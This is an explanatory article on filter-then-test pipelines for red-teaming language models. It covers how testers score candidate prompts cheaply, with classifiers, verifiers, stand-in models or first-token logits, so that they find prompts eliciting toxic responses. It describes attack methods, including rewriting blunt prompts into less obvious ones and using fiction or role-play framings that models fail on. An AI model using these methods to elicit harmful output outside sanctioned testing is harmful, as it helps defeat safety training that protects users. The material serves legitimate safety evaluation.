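# Filter-then-test pipelines for finding toxic responses from language models

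## What a filter-then-test pipeline does

A filter-then-test pipeline finds prompts that lead a language model to produce toxic text, without sending the model every candidate prompt. A language model is a program that writes a response to a piece of text, called the prompt. Toxic text here means insults, threats, slurs, attacks on groups of people and unwanted sexual remarks. Each response from a large model takes money or computing time, and most responses are harmless. The tester therefore first scores all the prompts with a method that needs less of both, then sends the model only those that look likely to produce toxic text. The name echoes the "sequential filter-test process" that Yang, Chen and colleagues described in *DistillSeq* (2024).

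This kind of testing is part of red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before its users do. Much of the early work relied on people to write the attacks. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published 38,961 of these attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Writing prompts by hand limits their number and variety. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used a language model to write them instead.

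Their set-up had three stages. Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, and a rough measure of a model's size), wrote half a million different questions to continue an opening line that announced a list of questions to ask someone. A chatbot version of the same model, Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, replied to each. A smaller model of 1.4 billion parameters, which the team had trained to recognise offensive replies, then classified 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. There was no filter, so the 280-billion-parameter chatbot also answered more than 480,000 questions without giving a reply that was classified as offensive.

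One way to waste fewer queries is to improve the question writer. Perez and colleagues also tried this, using reinforcement learning to reward the writer for questions that drew offensive replies. In their most aggressive setting, more than 40% of the questions drew one, but the writer achieved this by repeating much the same question. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of its questions, which asked things like what one would do if one were invisible. *Active Attacks* (2025), which starts from a similar loop with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward, explains that a writer that only maximises toxicity settles on a few kinds of prompt that work, which reduces coverage. *AutoRed* (2025) says that safety testing needs prompts that are both numerous and diverse, so there is a case for generating a broad range of questions and selecting from them afterwards.

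Testing every prompt is still wasteful with newer models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation), 94.67% of responses were harmless, compared with 99.53% with the claude.ai website's system prompt. The test measures help with harmful requests rather than toxic language, and Anthropic deliberately grades it strictly, so the figures only indicate a rough scale. At the 0.47% failure rate with the claude.ai prompt, a tester who sends every prompt would need more than 200 responses, on average, to find one failure, even though all the prompts ask for something harmful.

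### From pool to failures

The target model is the model being tested, including its settings, such as the system prompt. Fable 5.1 failed about eleven times as often without the website's system prompt as with it, so changing the system prompt effectively changes the target.

The tester first collects a pool of candidate prompts, which are prompts that might be sent to the target model. They can come from people, from an existing dataset or from another language model, as with the half million questions for Gopher. Later steps cannot find prompts that are missing from the pool.

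The filter then uses little compute to score each candidate, and the scores determine which candidates the target model receives. An obvious score is prompt toxicity, or how toxic the prompt itself is, but many toxic responses can follow prompts that aren't toxic. Only about 2.3% of the questions that Gopher wrote without special training were offensive, while 3.7% drew offensive replies. Even if every offensive question had drawn an offensive reply, more than a third of the offensive replies would have followed inoffensive questions. The usual alternative is to score prompts with a surrogate model, a small model trained to predict how the target model will respond.

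The tester then sends the best-scoring candidates to the target, and a judge decides whether each response is toxic. The judge may be a classifier, a language model or a person. Unlike the filter, it evaluates the actual response, often along with the prompt and the earlier conversation. Perez and colleagues found that classifiers that ignored the conversation had poor accuracy. They also found that missing a toxic response is worse than raising a false alarm, because people can weed out false alarms afterwards, while missed responses are lost. Lowering the judge's threshold catches some of these but produces more false alarms. The filter can also discard prompts that would have drawn toxic responses, and a more sensitive judge can't recover those failures because the prompts never reach the target.

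A failure is a prompt to which the target model gives a response that the judge calls toxic. This definition depends on the judge, so someone must first decide what counts as toxic. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper and colleagues (2023) compare red teaming with a ready-made toxicity classifier to looking for a needle in a haystack, but say that real red teaming is often closer to "searching for a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles". They therefore have people examine the model's outputs and choose the labels before the attack begins.

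The definition also leaves open how many responses to take per prompt. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a civil response on one attempt and a vile one on the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that most evaluations take one or a few responses per prompt, and that some prompts produced a harmful response only after 10,000 or more attempts. Whether such a prompt counts as a failure depends on how many times the tester tries it, so a pipeline needs a fixed rule, the simplest being one response per prompt.

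Finally, the tester records the failures and sorts them into types that share a cause or form, such as insults given in reply to insults, or slurs in an innocent-looking story. Perez and colleagues sorted their roughly 18,000 failures into 100 clusters by the wording of the questions. One cluster contained questions that invited the chatbot to imagine acting without consequences, to which it readily gave toxic replies. As the "invisible" questions show, counting failures without also counting types can be misleading.

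Keeping the rejected prompts lets the tester draw an audit sample, a random selection of them that is sent to the target model anyway to estimate what the filter missed. The rejected prompts can also help find other problems. Perez and colleagues had sent every question to the target model, so they could later search the same half million replies for text copied from the training data, and they found 1,709 cases. A filter built to predict offensive replies would not have selected for the questions that produced those cases.

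### How it differs from a moderation filter

A moderation filter is a classifier that a company runs on live traffic to protect users and the public. It may compute much the same score as a test filter, but it blocks the prompts that look dangerous, whereas a test filter keeps those prompts and drops the rest.

The resemblance can extend beyond the score to the order of the stages, with one that uses little compute followed by one that uses more. To screen for requests about hacking, Anthropic runs a probe, a light classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on all of Fable 5.1's traffic. Whatever the probe flags goes to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also lists system-level safety classifiers, as one layer between the refusals trained into the model and the detection of misuse after the fact.

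A filter's mistakes have different consequences in moderation and in testing. When a moderation filter wrongly flags a prompt, a legitimate user gets no answer, whereas the same mistake by a test filter only wastes one of the tester's queries. If a moderation filter misses a dangerous prompt, the prompt may do harm, but someone can later examine the conversation. When a test filter rejects a prompt that would have drawn a toxic response, the prompt is never sent to the model, so there is no response to examine.

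The two filters should also select slightly different prompts. A crude request that the target model always refuses is worth blocking but is of no use to a tester. An innocent-looking request may be very useful. In Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the failures in several areas were concentrated in requests presented as a mockup, fiction or role play.

A tester also has to know which moderation filters are running during the test. Anthropic switched off its extra production safeguards for the harmful-request figures above. On most public interfaces, requests to Fable 5.1 that trigger its classifiers go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone testing through such an interface could mistake Opus 4.8's failures for Fable 5.1's.

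### A worked example

A filter's performance can be described with three percentages. The base rate is the percentage of prompts in the pool that cause failures. The hit rate is the percentage of prompts sent to the model that cause failures, which papers call the attack success rate or the red teaming success rate. Recall is the percentage of all failure-causing prompts in the pool that the filter selects.

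As an invented example, suppose a pool of 100,000 prompts contains 1,000 failures, a base rate of 1%. The filter passes 600 of the failures (60%) and discards the other 400. It also passes 4,950 of the 99,000 other prompts (5%). The tester therefore sends 5,550 prompts, about 94% fewer than the whole pool, and finds 600 failures, a hit rate of 10.8%. A random draw of 5,550 prompts would have found only about 56 failures.

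In symbols, if $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of the other prompts that the filter lets through, then

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

For a given pool, the hit rate depends only on the ratio of $f$ to $r$. Halving both, so that the filter passes 30% of the failures and 2.5% of the rest, leaves the hit rate at 10.8% but raises the number of missed failures from 400 to 700. Someone tuning the filter by hit rate alone would prefer a stricter one that passes 20% of the failures and 0.5% of the rest, because its hit rate is 28.8%, even though it misses 800 failures.

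The trouble is that the tester has nothing else to tune by. The 400 in the example is known only because the example is invented. A real tester has two counts, 5,550 prompts sent and 600 failures found, and these fit very different pools:

| Failures among the 94,450 rejected prompts | Failures in the whole pool | Base rate | Recall | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.6% | 100% | 10.8% |
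| 400 | 1,000 | 1% | 60% | 10.8% |
| 5,400 | 6,000 | 6% | 10% | 10.8% |

In the bottom row, the filter has missed nine out of ten failures, but the tester sees the same results as in the top row. The tester can tell the rows apart only by getting the model's responses to rejected prompts, not by running more queries with the prompts that the filter passed.

### Finding failures and estimating how common they are

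How much the missing 400 matter depends on what the test is for. Some testers want examples of failures so that developers can see how the model goes wrong and repair it. Others want to measure how common failures are. In 2022, the Anthropic team named discovering harmful outputs and measuring them as separate goals. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) both warn that finding a failure does not establish how frequent it is.

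When the goal is to find failures, the selection is meant to be biased toward them. The 600 failures are real to the extent that the judge is reliable, and developers can start fixing them without knowing the base rate. The useful measures are how many failures, and how many types of failure, the tester finds with a given number of queries.

Because the filter selects which prompts are tested, the hit rate of 10.8% is more than ten times the failure rate of the whole pool. Dividing the 600 failures found by all 100,000 prompts gives 0.6%, which is too low because it counts the 400 missed failures as harmless. Filtering also limits what a clean result shows. Perez and colleagues reason that if no test prompt draws a harmful reply, this is evidence of low risk on the kind of prompts tested. After filtering, it is evidence only about the kind of prompts that the filter lets through.

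Importance sampling lets statisticians estimate the probability of a rare event from a deliberately skewed sample. It draws more often from places where the event is likely, then gives those observations less weight to correct for the oversampling. *Estimating Tail Risks* applies this to a single fixed prompt. A deliberately unsafe model produces the responses, and the weights convert the result into a probability for the target model. The base rate of a pool concerns many prompts rather than one, but the same logic applies. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that one can turn any red-teaming method into an importance-sampling estimate as long as one can compute the weights.

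A filter with a hard cut-off does not meet that condition. The 94,450 rejected prompts had no chance of reaching the target model, and weighting the other 5,550 cannot make up for the missing responses. A tester who wants the number has to give every prompt in the pool a known, nonzero chance of being sent, most simply by adding an audit sample.

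## Choosing a cheap score for candidate prompts

The ideal score for a candidate prompt would be the probability that the target model gives a toxic response to it, but measuring that means querying the target. Testers therefore use a substitute score, which can come from a toxicity classifier that reads only the prompt, a verifier that has learned which prompts tend to draw toxic responses, a smaller model that answers in the target's place, or the first step of the target's own computation. Even a score that accurately measures something else, such as the prompt's toxicity, can be a poor predictor of whether the target's response will be toxic.

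### Prompt toxicity

An off-the-shelf toxicity classifier takes the least compute. Much of the research uses Perspective API, a Google service that scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The tester doesn't need access to the target model to score prompts this way.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) made the classic measurement of how prompt toxicity relates to output toxicity in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, cut each sentence in half, and used the first halves as prompts. Five language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, each wrote 25 short continuations per prompt. The models were unaligned, meaning nobody had trained them to refuse harmful requests. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of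 the toxic prompts (those scoring 0.5 or more) and for 50% of the non-toxic ones.

Prompt toxicity was therefore informative, but a filter based on it would have missed most of the failures. The set contained 77,272 non-toxic prompts and only 21,744 toxic ones. At GPT-3's rates, sending only the toxic prompts would have raised the hit rate from 58% to 87% but cut recall to 33%. Recall would probably be lower still on ordinary web text, because Gehman and colleagues oversampled toxic sentences.

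Some harmless-looking prompts reliably led to toxic continuations. The researchers found 1,225 prompts that drew at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 from each of the five models. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or stop partway through a stock phrase. A toxicity classifier is unlikely to give a prompt a high score for either feature.

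Newer models look different, at least in sentence completion. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compared four Llama and Gemma base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, and found less toxic output after tuning in every pair. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, measured toxic and non-toxic prompts separately:

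| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 79.3% | 4.7% |

For the base Llama model, the output toxicity percentage is about five times as high for toxic prompts as for non-toxic ones. For the tuned model it is 24 times as high, so tuning made prompt toxicity a better predictor of toxic output on this task. The paper describes these percentages as average toxicity scores, but several exceed the maximum scores it reports for the same outputs, which is impossible for an average. They are more likely to be the share of outputs that scored above some threshold.

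If these figures are failure rates, a filter that selects toxic prompts could still have low recall, because such prompts may be rare in the pool. About 2.3% of Gopher's questions were toxic. In a pool with that mix and the tuned Llama model's failure rates, sending only the toxic prompts to the model would give a hit rate of 63%, against a base rate of 4%, but would miss 64% of the failures.

The classifier also makes mistakes about toxicity itself. Gehman and colleagues found 88% agreement between their own judgements and Perspective's on text from the web, but only 80% on text written by GPT-2. They also cite evidence that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority groups or is in African American English. If the tester uses the same classifier as the filter and the judge, this bias affects both steps. Harmless prompts about a minority group pass the filter,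 and harmless responses about that group count as failures. Zhang and colleagues found that terms for minority groups often appeared in toxic contexts in their data, but Perspective scored the outputs, so some of that pattern may come from the classifier.

A prompt-only score also doesn't reflect the target model's settings, such as its system prompt. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tests reasoning models on 1,200 toxic prompts from the 2020 collection under three system prompts. The instruction is only to continue the text in the first, to write toxic text in the second, and to avoid toxic text in the third. Perspective gives each prompt the same score in all three conditions, even if the model behaves differently.

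### Why a toxic prompt may get a harmless response

Prompt toxicity is probably less useful for testing a chatbot than sentence-completion results suggest. A model given the first half of an abusive sentence tends to continue in the same tone, whereas a direct request for abuse is easier to recognise and refuse.

If a refusal is never toxic, the probability of a toxic response splits into two factors:

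$$P(\text{toxic response}) = P(\text{no refusal}) \times P(\text{toxic response} \mid \text{no refusal}).$$

A more toxic prompt tends to make any answer more likely to be toxic, but it also tends to make an aligned model less likely to answer. Suppose a target model answers a blatant request for slurs 1% of the time, and 90% of those answers are toxic. The chance of a toxic response is then 0.9%. If the same model nearly always continues an innocent-looking story about a feud, and 5% of the continuations contain slurs, the story is about five times as likely to produce a toxic response. These numbers are invented, but they show how selecting the most offensive prompts can find fewer failures than selecting prompts at random.

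*AutoRed* reports figures for a related case, harmful requests rather than abusive language. The researchers first asked GPT-4o only whether a prompt might trigger a risky response. It flagged at least 99.4% of the prompts in each of four existing sets of harmful questions, written largely by people. When GPT-4o answered the same sets, no more than 3.1% of the responses were harmful. It flagged fewer of the 820 prompts that the researchers rated as their own hardest, 70%, but gave harmful responses to 82% of them. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged only 18% of these prompts.

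A tester who sent only the prompts that GPT-4o flags would send nearly all of the old questions, which hardly ever work, and would drop 30% of the prompts that work best. GPT-4o is right that the old questions request harmful content, but models have learned to refuse them.

Evidence on toxic language supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) describes a search method that repeatedly rewrites prompts to draw more toxic responses from aligned models. Its prompts did significantly better than baselines that included ready-made sets of toxic prompts. Choosing prompts by the responses they drew was clearly worth the effort, but this result doesn't show whether the successful rewrites looked less toxic than the ready-made prompts.

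### A verifier that predicts whether a prompt will work

*AutoRed* (October 2025) uses a small language model as a verifier to predict whether a prompt will succeed without querying the target. The verifier scores each prompt from 0 to 6.

To get training data, the researchers gave another model, Mistral Large 2, short descriptions of invented people, called personas. They asked it to write prompts from each persona's point of view that would indirectly draw out harmful information. They sent 50,000 of these prompts to six small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and labeled each prompt with the number of models whose responses Llama Guard 2 judged unsafe. They then trained Llama 3 8B to predict the label from the persona and the prompt.

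On 2,000 test prompts, the verifier distinguished poorly between neighbouring scores, so the researchers evaluated it on the simpler task of predicting whether a prompt had fooled more than three models. Of the prompts it predicted had fooled more than three, 68% had (a precision of 0.68). The researchers did not report recall.

Two of their other results allow a rough estimate. In one experiment they scored 100,000 new prompts, and in another they took about 1,000 prompts at each of the lower scores and sent them to larger models, including GPT-4o. Multiplying the number of prompts at each score by GPT-4o's failure rate at that score gives the expected number of failures:

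| Verifier score | Prompts per 100,000 | GPT-4o failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 81.8% | 34 |
| 5 | 331 | 77.7% | 257 |
| 4 | 217 | 53.2% | 115 |
| 3 | 266 | 42.6% | 113 |
| 2 | 478 | 36.8% | 176 |
| 1 | 10,102 | 4.7% | 478 |
| 0 | 88,564 | 0.6% | 531 |

The score clearly helps predict failures, since the failure rate rises at every step. But the researchers kept only prompts with a score of 5 or 6 for their test sets. In this pool, that cut-off would select 373 prompts and find about 291 of some 1,700 failures, a recall of 17%. Testing every prompt that scores at least 1 would take 11,436 queries and find 69% of the failures. The remaining 31% are in the group with a score of 0, which is so large that it contains more failures than any other group despite a failure rate of only 0.6%.

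That bottom row is also the least certain. A rate of 0.6% in 1,000 prompts is about six failures, and sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.3%. Recall at a cut-off of 5 would be about 21% if the true rate is 0.2% and 13% if it is 1.3%, so it is low either way.

This is partly because the score counts how many of six models a prompt works on, which favours weaknesses that the six share. A prompt that exploits a peculiarity of one model gets a label of 1, however reliably it works on that model. Such a score suits the original aim of building a test set for many models, but a tester with a single target may care most about the failures peculiar to it. Training on the target's own responses, as testers do with a surrogate model, avoids this problem.

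According to the researchers, prompts that the verifier scores low are either harmless (a film fan asking what one can learn from a villain's strategies) or so blunt that models refuse them. A toxicity classifier would put these two kinds of prompt at opposite ends of its scale.

#### Revising the prompts that score low

AutoRed sends low-scoring prompts back to the model that wrote them, along with the persona and a request for a less obvious version, and the verifier scores the result. In a test on 50,000 prompts with a score of 0, one round with Mistral Large 2 turned 618 of them (1.2%) into prompts with a score of 5 or 6, compared with 0.4% of newly written prompts. Two more rounds produced 611 and 613. The much smaller Mistral 7B produced 1,628 in its first round.

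In the first round, revised prompts succeeded against GPT-4o 61.5% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the prompts they replaced. But new prompts that scored 5 or 6 at the first attempt succeeded 78% to 82% of the time, so the same score corresponded to a lower success rate after revision. One would expect this when a loop rewrites prompts until they pass the verifier, because some will pass only through the verifier's errors. A tester who uses such a loop should measure the hit rate of revised prompts separately.

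The researchers also tested the personas by having the model write 100,000 prompts without them. The verifier gave only 26 of these a score of 5 or 6, compared with 373 when the model used personas. But the verifier was trained on prompts with personas, so some of the gap may come from it scoring prompts without them less accurately.

#### What the verifier saves

*AutoRed* presents the verifier as a way to improve efficiency but reports no saving in time or money. The researchers generated two million prompts and labelled 50,000 of them using 300,000 responses from the small models. Labelling the other 1.95 million the same way would have taken another 11.7 million responses. The verifier replaced those responses with 1.95 million short outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model.

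The high success rates also depend on Llama Guard 2 as the judge. On 200 examples, its verdicts matched the majority view of three human experts fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.83. But one of the paper's two case-study responses lists weaknesses in satellite protocols and advises how to fix them, and the other lists home remedies for a dog's infection and advises seeing a vet. If responses like these count as failures, some of what the verifier learned to find is fairly ordinary professional advice.

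### A smaller model in the target's place

A tester can get a real response from a model that takes less compute to run than the target, instead of predicting a response from the prompt. This stand-in model answers every candidate prompt, the judge scores the answers, and the tester sends the target the prompts that made the stand-in fail. The method requires no training, only one response and one judgement per prompt, or several of each if the tester wants to estimate how often the stand-in fails. How well it works depends on whether the two models fail on the same prompts.

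For toxic language, the most direct evidence comes from *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025). *ToxSearch* used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters prompts and keeps the best ones, to find 437 prompts that drew relatively toxic responses from Llama 3.1 8B. It then sent each prompt once to six other models. The mean toxicity score of the responses was 0.342 on the original model and between 0.158 and 0.240 on the others, which is 30% to 54% lower.

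The results give little support for the idea that a smaller model from the same family makes the best stand-in. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model had the lowest mean (0.158), and the 1-billion-parameter version had a middling one (0.193). Qwen 2.5 7B, from a different company, had the highest (0.240). The paper's conclusion mentions stronger transfer within the Llama family, which does not match these figures. Refusals may explain part of the result. Shelar and Desell classed 44% of the 3-billion-parameter model's responses as refusals or otherwise invalid, compared with 6% for the original model.

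The drop probably overstates how much the models differ. Shelar and Desell selected the prompts for their high scores on Llama 3.1 8B, with one response per prompt, and some of those scores would have been high by chance. Resending the prompts to that model would probably have produced a lower mean too. Even on the original model, half of the prompts scored 0.333 or less, well below the usual 0.5 threshold for calling a response toxic.

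*Analyzing the Safety of Japanese Large Language Models in Stereotype-Triggering Prompts* (2025) compares models on a common set of prompts, which avoids this kind of selection. The toxicity scores of responses were positively correlated for every pair of models, most strongly for Gemma and Qwen. One pair had a correlation of 0.513, so one model's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the other's.

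Using several stand-ins may help. AutoRed's hardest prompts, which its verifier predicted would work on all six small models, succeeded 84% of the time against DeepSeek's larger chat model and 82% against GPT-4o, but only 44% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The small models included members of the DeepSeek family but none from OpenAI or Anthropic, so good results didn't require a small model from the target's family. These models are all from 2024, and it is unclear how well small models would predict the failures of much stronger ones. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves to future work the question of whether failures of the open model GPT-OSS-20B predict failures of larger commercial models.

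Evidence from moderation is more encouraging. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) used models with between 125 million and 1 billion parameters to draft responses to prompts meant for models with up to 72 billion. A safety classifier given both the prompt and the drafts missed about a third fewer attacks on average than one given only the prompt, though the improvement varied widely. How often attacks on a large model also worked on a small one depended on the pair of models. The method works even when any single draft is unreliable, because attacks make small models misbehave more often than ordinary prompts do.

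That result is only partly useful to a tester. A moderation system benefits from a stand-in that fails more easily than the target, because it gives early warning of an attack. In a test, such a stand-in only wastes queries, but one that refuses prompts the target would answer makes the tester miss failures. Shelar and Desell's refusal figures show that a smaller model can be the more cautious one. They only transferred prompts that had already worked on the first model, so their results can't show how many failures a more cautious stand-in would miss.

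*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) studies whether attacks that need little compute can predict how well a model withstands attacks that need more, using 33 open models and 300 harmful prompts. Such predictions would help someone decide which model to test, but a filter has to compare prompts rather than whole models.

### The start of the target's own response

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Many refusals open in the same few ways, so the probabilities for the first token of a response indicate how likely the model is to refuse.

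In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) began with a slower version of this idea. They had Llama 2 respond to each of 200 prompts 100 times and counted the refusals. Toxic prompts drew many more refusals than benign ones, and even when the model answered a toxic prompt, its probability of refusing was often raised. Generating 100 responses per prompt takes far too much compute, so they looked instead at the first-token logits for words such as "Sorry" and "Cannot". A single logit separated toxic prompts from benign ones about as well as the refusal counts did.

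Their full method, MULI, uses every token in the vocabulary. If $p_i$ is the probability that the response starts with token $i$, the method computes the log-odds $\ln p_i - \ln(1-p_i)$ and rescales them to a standard mean and spread, which gives $z_i$. The score for the prompt is

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

The weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ come from logistic regression on prompts labeled toxic or benign. A penalty on the size of the weights keeps most of them close to zero, so relatively few tokens have much effect on the score.

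On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, MULI caught 42.5% of the toxic prompts when it could wrongly flag only 0.1% of the benign ones. Under the same limit, Llama Guard caught 5.3% and OpenAI's moderation service caught 6.1%. A limit that strict suits moderation, but a filter that selects prompts for testing can tolerate many more false alarms. With a 10% limit, MULI's advantage was smaller. It caught 98.3% of the toxic prompts, compared with 90.9% for Llama Guard and 86.2% for OpenAI's service.

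All of these figures concern toxic prompts. MULI is trained on labels for whether the prompt is toxic, with no information about whether the target went on to produce a toxic response. A high score often means that the target is about to refuse, so a tester who sends the highest-scoring prompts may collect many refusals.

The same signal might be more useful for finding prompts that the target is unlikely to refuse. Using the first-token probabilities takes little compute and gives an estimate of the chance of a refusal, one of the two factors in the formula above. A toxicity classifier roughly estimates the other, so a tester could combine them to look for prompts that seem likely to lead to toxic text and unlikely to be refused. Hu and colleagues did not test this, and a response can also start politely and turn abusive later.

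Some of the toxic prompts that MULI scored lowest were very long texts with a little harmful content, or inconspicuous attempts to get around the model's training. An aligned model might answer such prompts, so missing them is also a problem for testing. The method works less well with weakly aligned models, which give fewer signs of refusing, and with compressed models. Compressing Llama 2 7B to lower numerical precision cut the detection rate at the 0.1% limit from 43.9% to 18.2%. Detection can also drop on different data. On a second set of user prompts, a version trained on that set caught 66.9% of toxic prompts at the same limit, while the version trained on ToxicChat caught 31.3%.

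"Free" in the title refers to moderation, where the model processes the user's prompt anyway. A test filter has to run a partial query on every candidate, including those it rejects, because the target must process the whole prompt before it can produce first-token probabilities. For rejected candidates, the tester avoids generating the rest of the response and judging it. That may be most of the computation when prompts are short and responses are long, but little of it in the opposite case.

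The tester also needs the logits, which an ordinary chat interface does not provide. *Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (2024) requires similar access because it trains a classifier on embeddings, the numerical representations of a prompt inside the model under test. This classifier, too, predicts whether the prompt is toxic.

### The scores compared

| Score | Cost per candidate | Access to the target | Typical error |
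|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt toxicity from a classifier | One run of a small classifier | None | Passes blatant prompts that the target refuses; rejects innocent-looking prompts that draw toxic responses |
| Verifier, as in *AutoRed* | One short output from a small language model, plus the responses needed to train it | None, if other models supply the training responses | Favours weaknesses that the training models share; rejects failures peculiar to the target |
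| Stand-in model | One or more responses from a smaller model, plus a judgement of each | None | Passes prompts that fool only the stand-in; rejects prompts that only the stand-in refuses |
| First-token signal, as in MULI | One reading of the prompt by the target, without the rest of the response | First-token logits | Passes prompts that the target is about to refuse; rejects inconspicuous attacks |

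## Labelling responses and training a filter on them

A tester who cares about one target can train a small surrogate model on that target's responses. The tester sends the target a few thousand prompts, has a judge label the responses, and trains the surrogate to predict the label from the prompt alone. The surrogate then scores the rest of the prompt pool. Because it learns to predict the judge's labels, including the wrong ones, the tester has to decide before training how far to trust the judge and how many responses to judge per prompt.

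### How judge errors get into the labels

A judge can miss a toxic response or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. When toxic responses are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections. If $p$ is the share of responses that are toxic, $m$ the share of toxic responses that the judge misses, and $e$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, then the share of toxic labels that are wrong is

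$$\frac{e(1-p)}{e(1-p) + (1-m)p}.$$

Yang and colleagues, whose DistillSeq uses Perspective API as its judge, compared Perspective with human labels on 1,000 online comments. Two researchers labelled the comments, a third settled their disagreements, and Perspective matched the result 92.3% of the time. If it mislabelled 7.7% of toxic responses and 7.7% of harmless ones, a quarter of its toxic labels would be wrong when 20% of responses are toxic, and 89% would be wrong when 1% are.

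In principle, a filter can still work with this many labelling errors. The chance that a response gets a toxic label is $e + (1-m-e)p$, which still rises with $p$, so errors that affect all prompts equally don't change which prompts rank highest. But they make differences between prompts harder to learn. A prompt that never draws a toxic response would get a toxic label 7.7% of the time, and a prompt that draws a toxic response 10% of the time would get a toxic label 16% of the time. The tester needs far more examples to tell these prompts apart than with a perfect judge.

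Errors that depend on the subject or wording are worse, because more data only helps the filter learn them. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples from a decade of research. Perspective overrates the toxicity of text about minority groups. It gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also tends to miss hateful remarks that rely on background knowledge, and it flags replies that argue against hate. A filter trained on such labels would send the target too few prompts that lead to insults in Hindi.

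According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, fewer than 100 English words, and the published documentation omits this limit. A response that starts politely and turns abusive in its third paragraph would therefore be labelled harmless. Perspective also does not take account of the conversation. Because it measures rudeness, it can give a low score to a courteous response that explains how to commit fraud, which is a problem when testing for harmful help but not when testing for toxic language.

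The check by Yang and colleagues covers little of this. It used comments written by people rather than language models, taken from a dataset associated with Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that makes Perspective. Gehman and colleagues found that Perspective agreed less with human judgement on text written by GPT-2 than on text from the web, so its accuracy on a target's responses may well be below 92.3%.

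#### Choosing a cut-off

The tester has to pick a cut-off to turn Perspective's score into a label. Yang and colleagues used 0.7, citing the documentation, while Gehman and colleagues used 0.5. Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of a real model's responses with that score are toxic.

In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) report results across a range of toxicity cut-offs. They trained a small language model to write prompts, rewarding it both for toxic responses from the target and for prompts unlike its earlier ones. A hate-speech classifier based on RoBERTa, a small model that processes text, scored the responses for toxicity. In tests on instruction-following models, the method drew more toxic responses than earlier methods at every cut-off.

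The finding could still depend on the classifier, which both supplied the reward in training and scored the results. A prompt writer could therefore do well by eliciting harmless responses that the classifier wrongly labels toxic. Trying a range of cut-offs can't reveal this, but a second classifier trained on different data might.

DistillSeq has a similar circularity. It takes its prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which used Perspective scores to set its mix of web sentences. DistillSeq then used Perspective both to label the training responses and to determine which filtered prompts had worked. If the filter partly learned Perspective's mistakes, those mistakes would inflate its hit rate. Having people, or a different classifier, judge a sample of the final responses would show how much of the gain is real.

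### Replacing Perspective API

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will stay active only until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Jigsaw accepted requests for access or higher quotas only until February 2026, so a tester who didn't already have access can't start using it now.

The closure will also make old results impossible to reproduce exactly. This was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users request an earlier version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. A filter trained on labels from one version and tested on labels from another could appear to lose accuracy even if the target had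 not changed.

There is no direct replacement. Hartmann and colleagues review the main candidates:

| Judge | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open model that the tester can keep | Trained on Jigsaw's data; covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18; treats profanity as toxic whatever the intent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free | Fixed list of 13 categories; OpenAI can change the model behind the same name |
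| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open models; the tester can write the definition of unsafe text | Results depend on that wording, so the tester has to record it |

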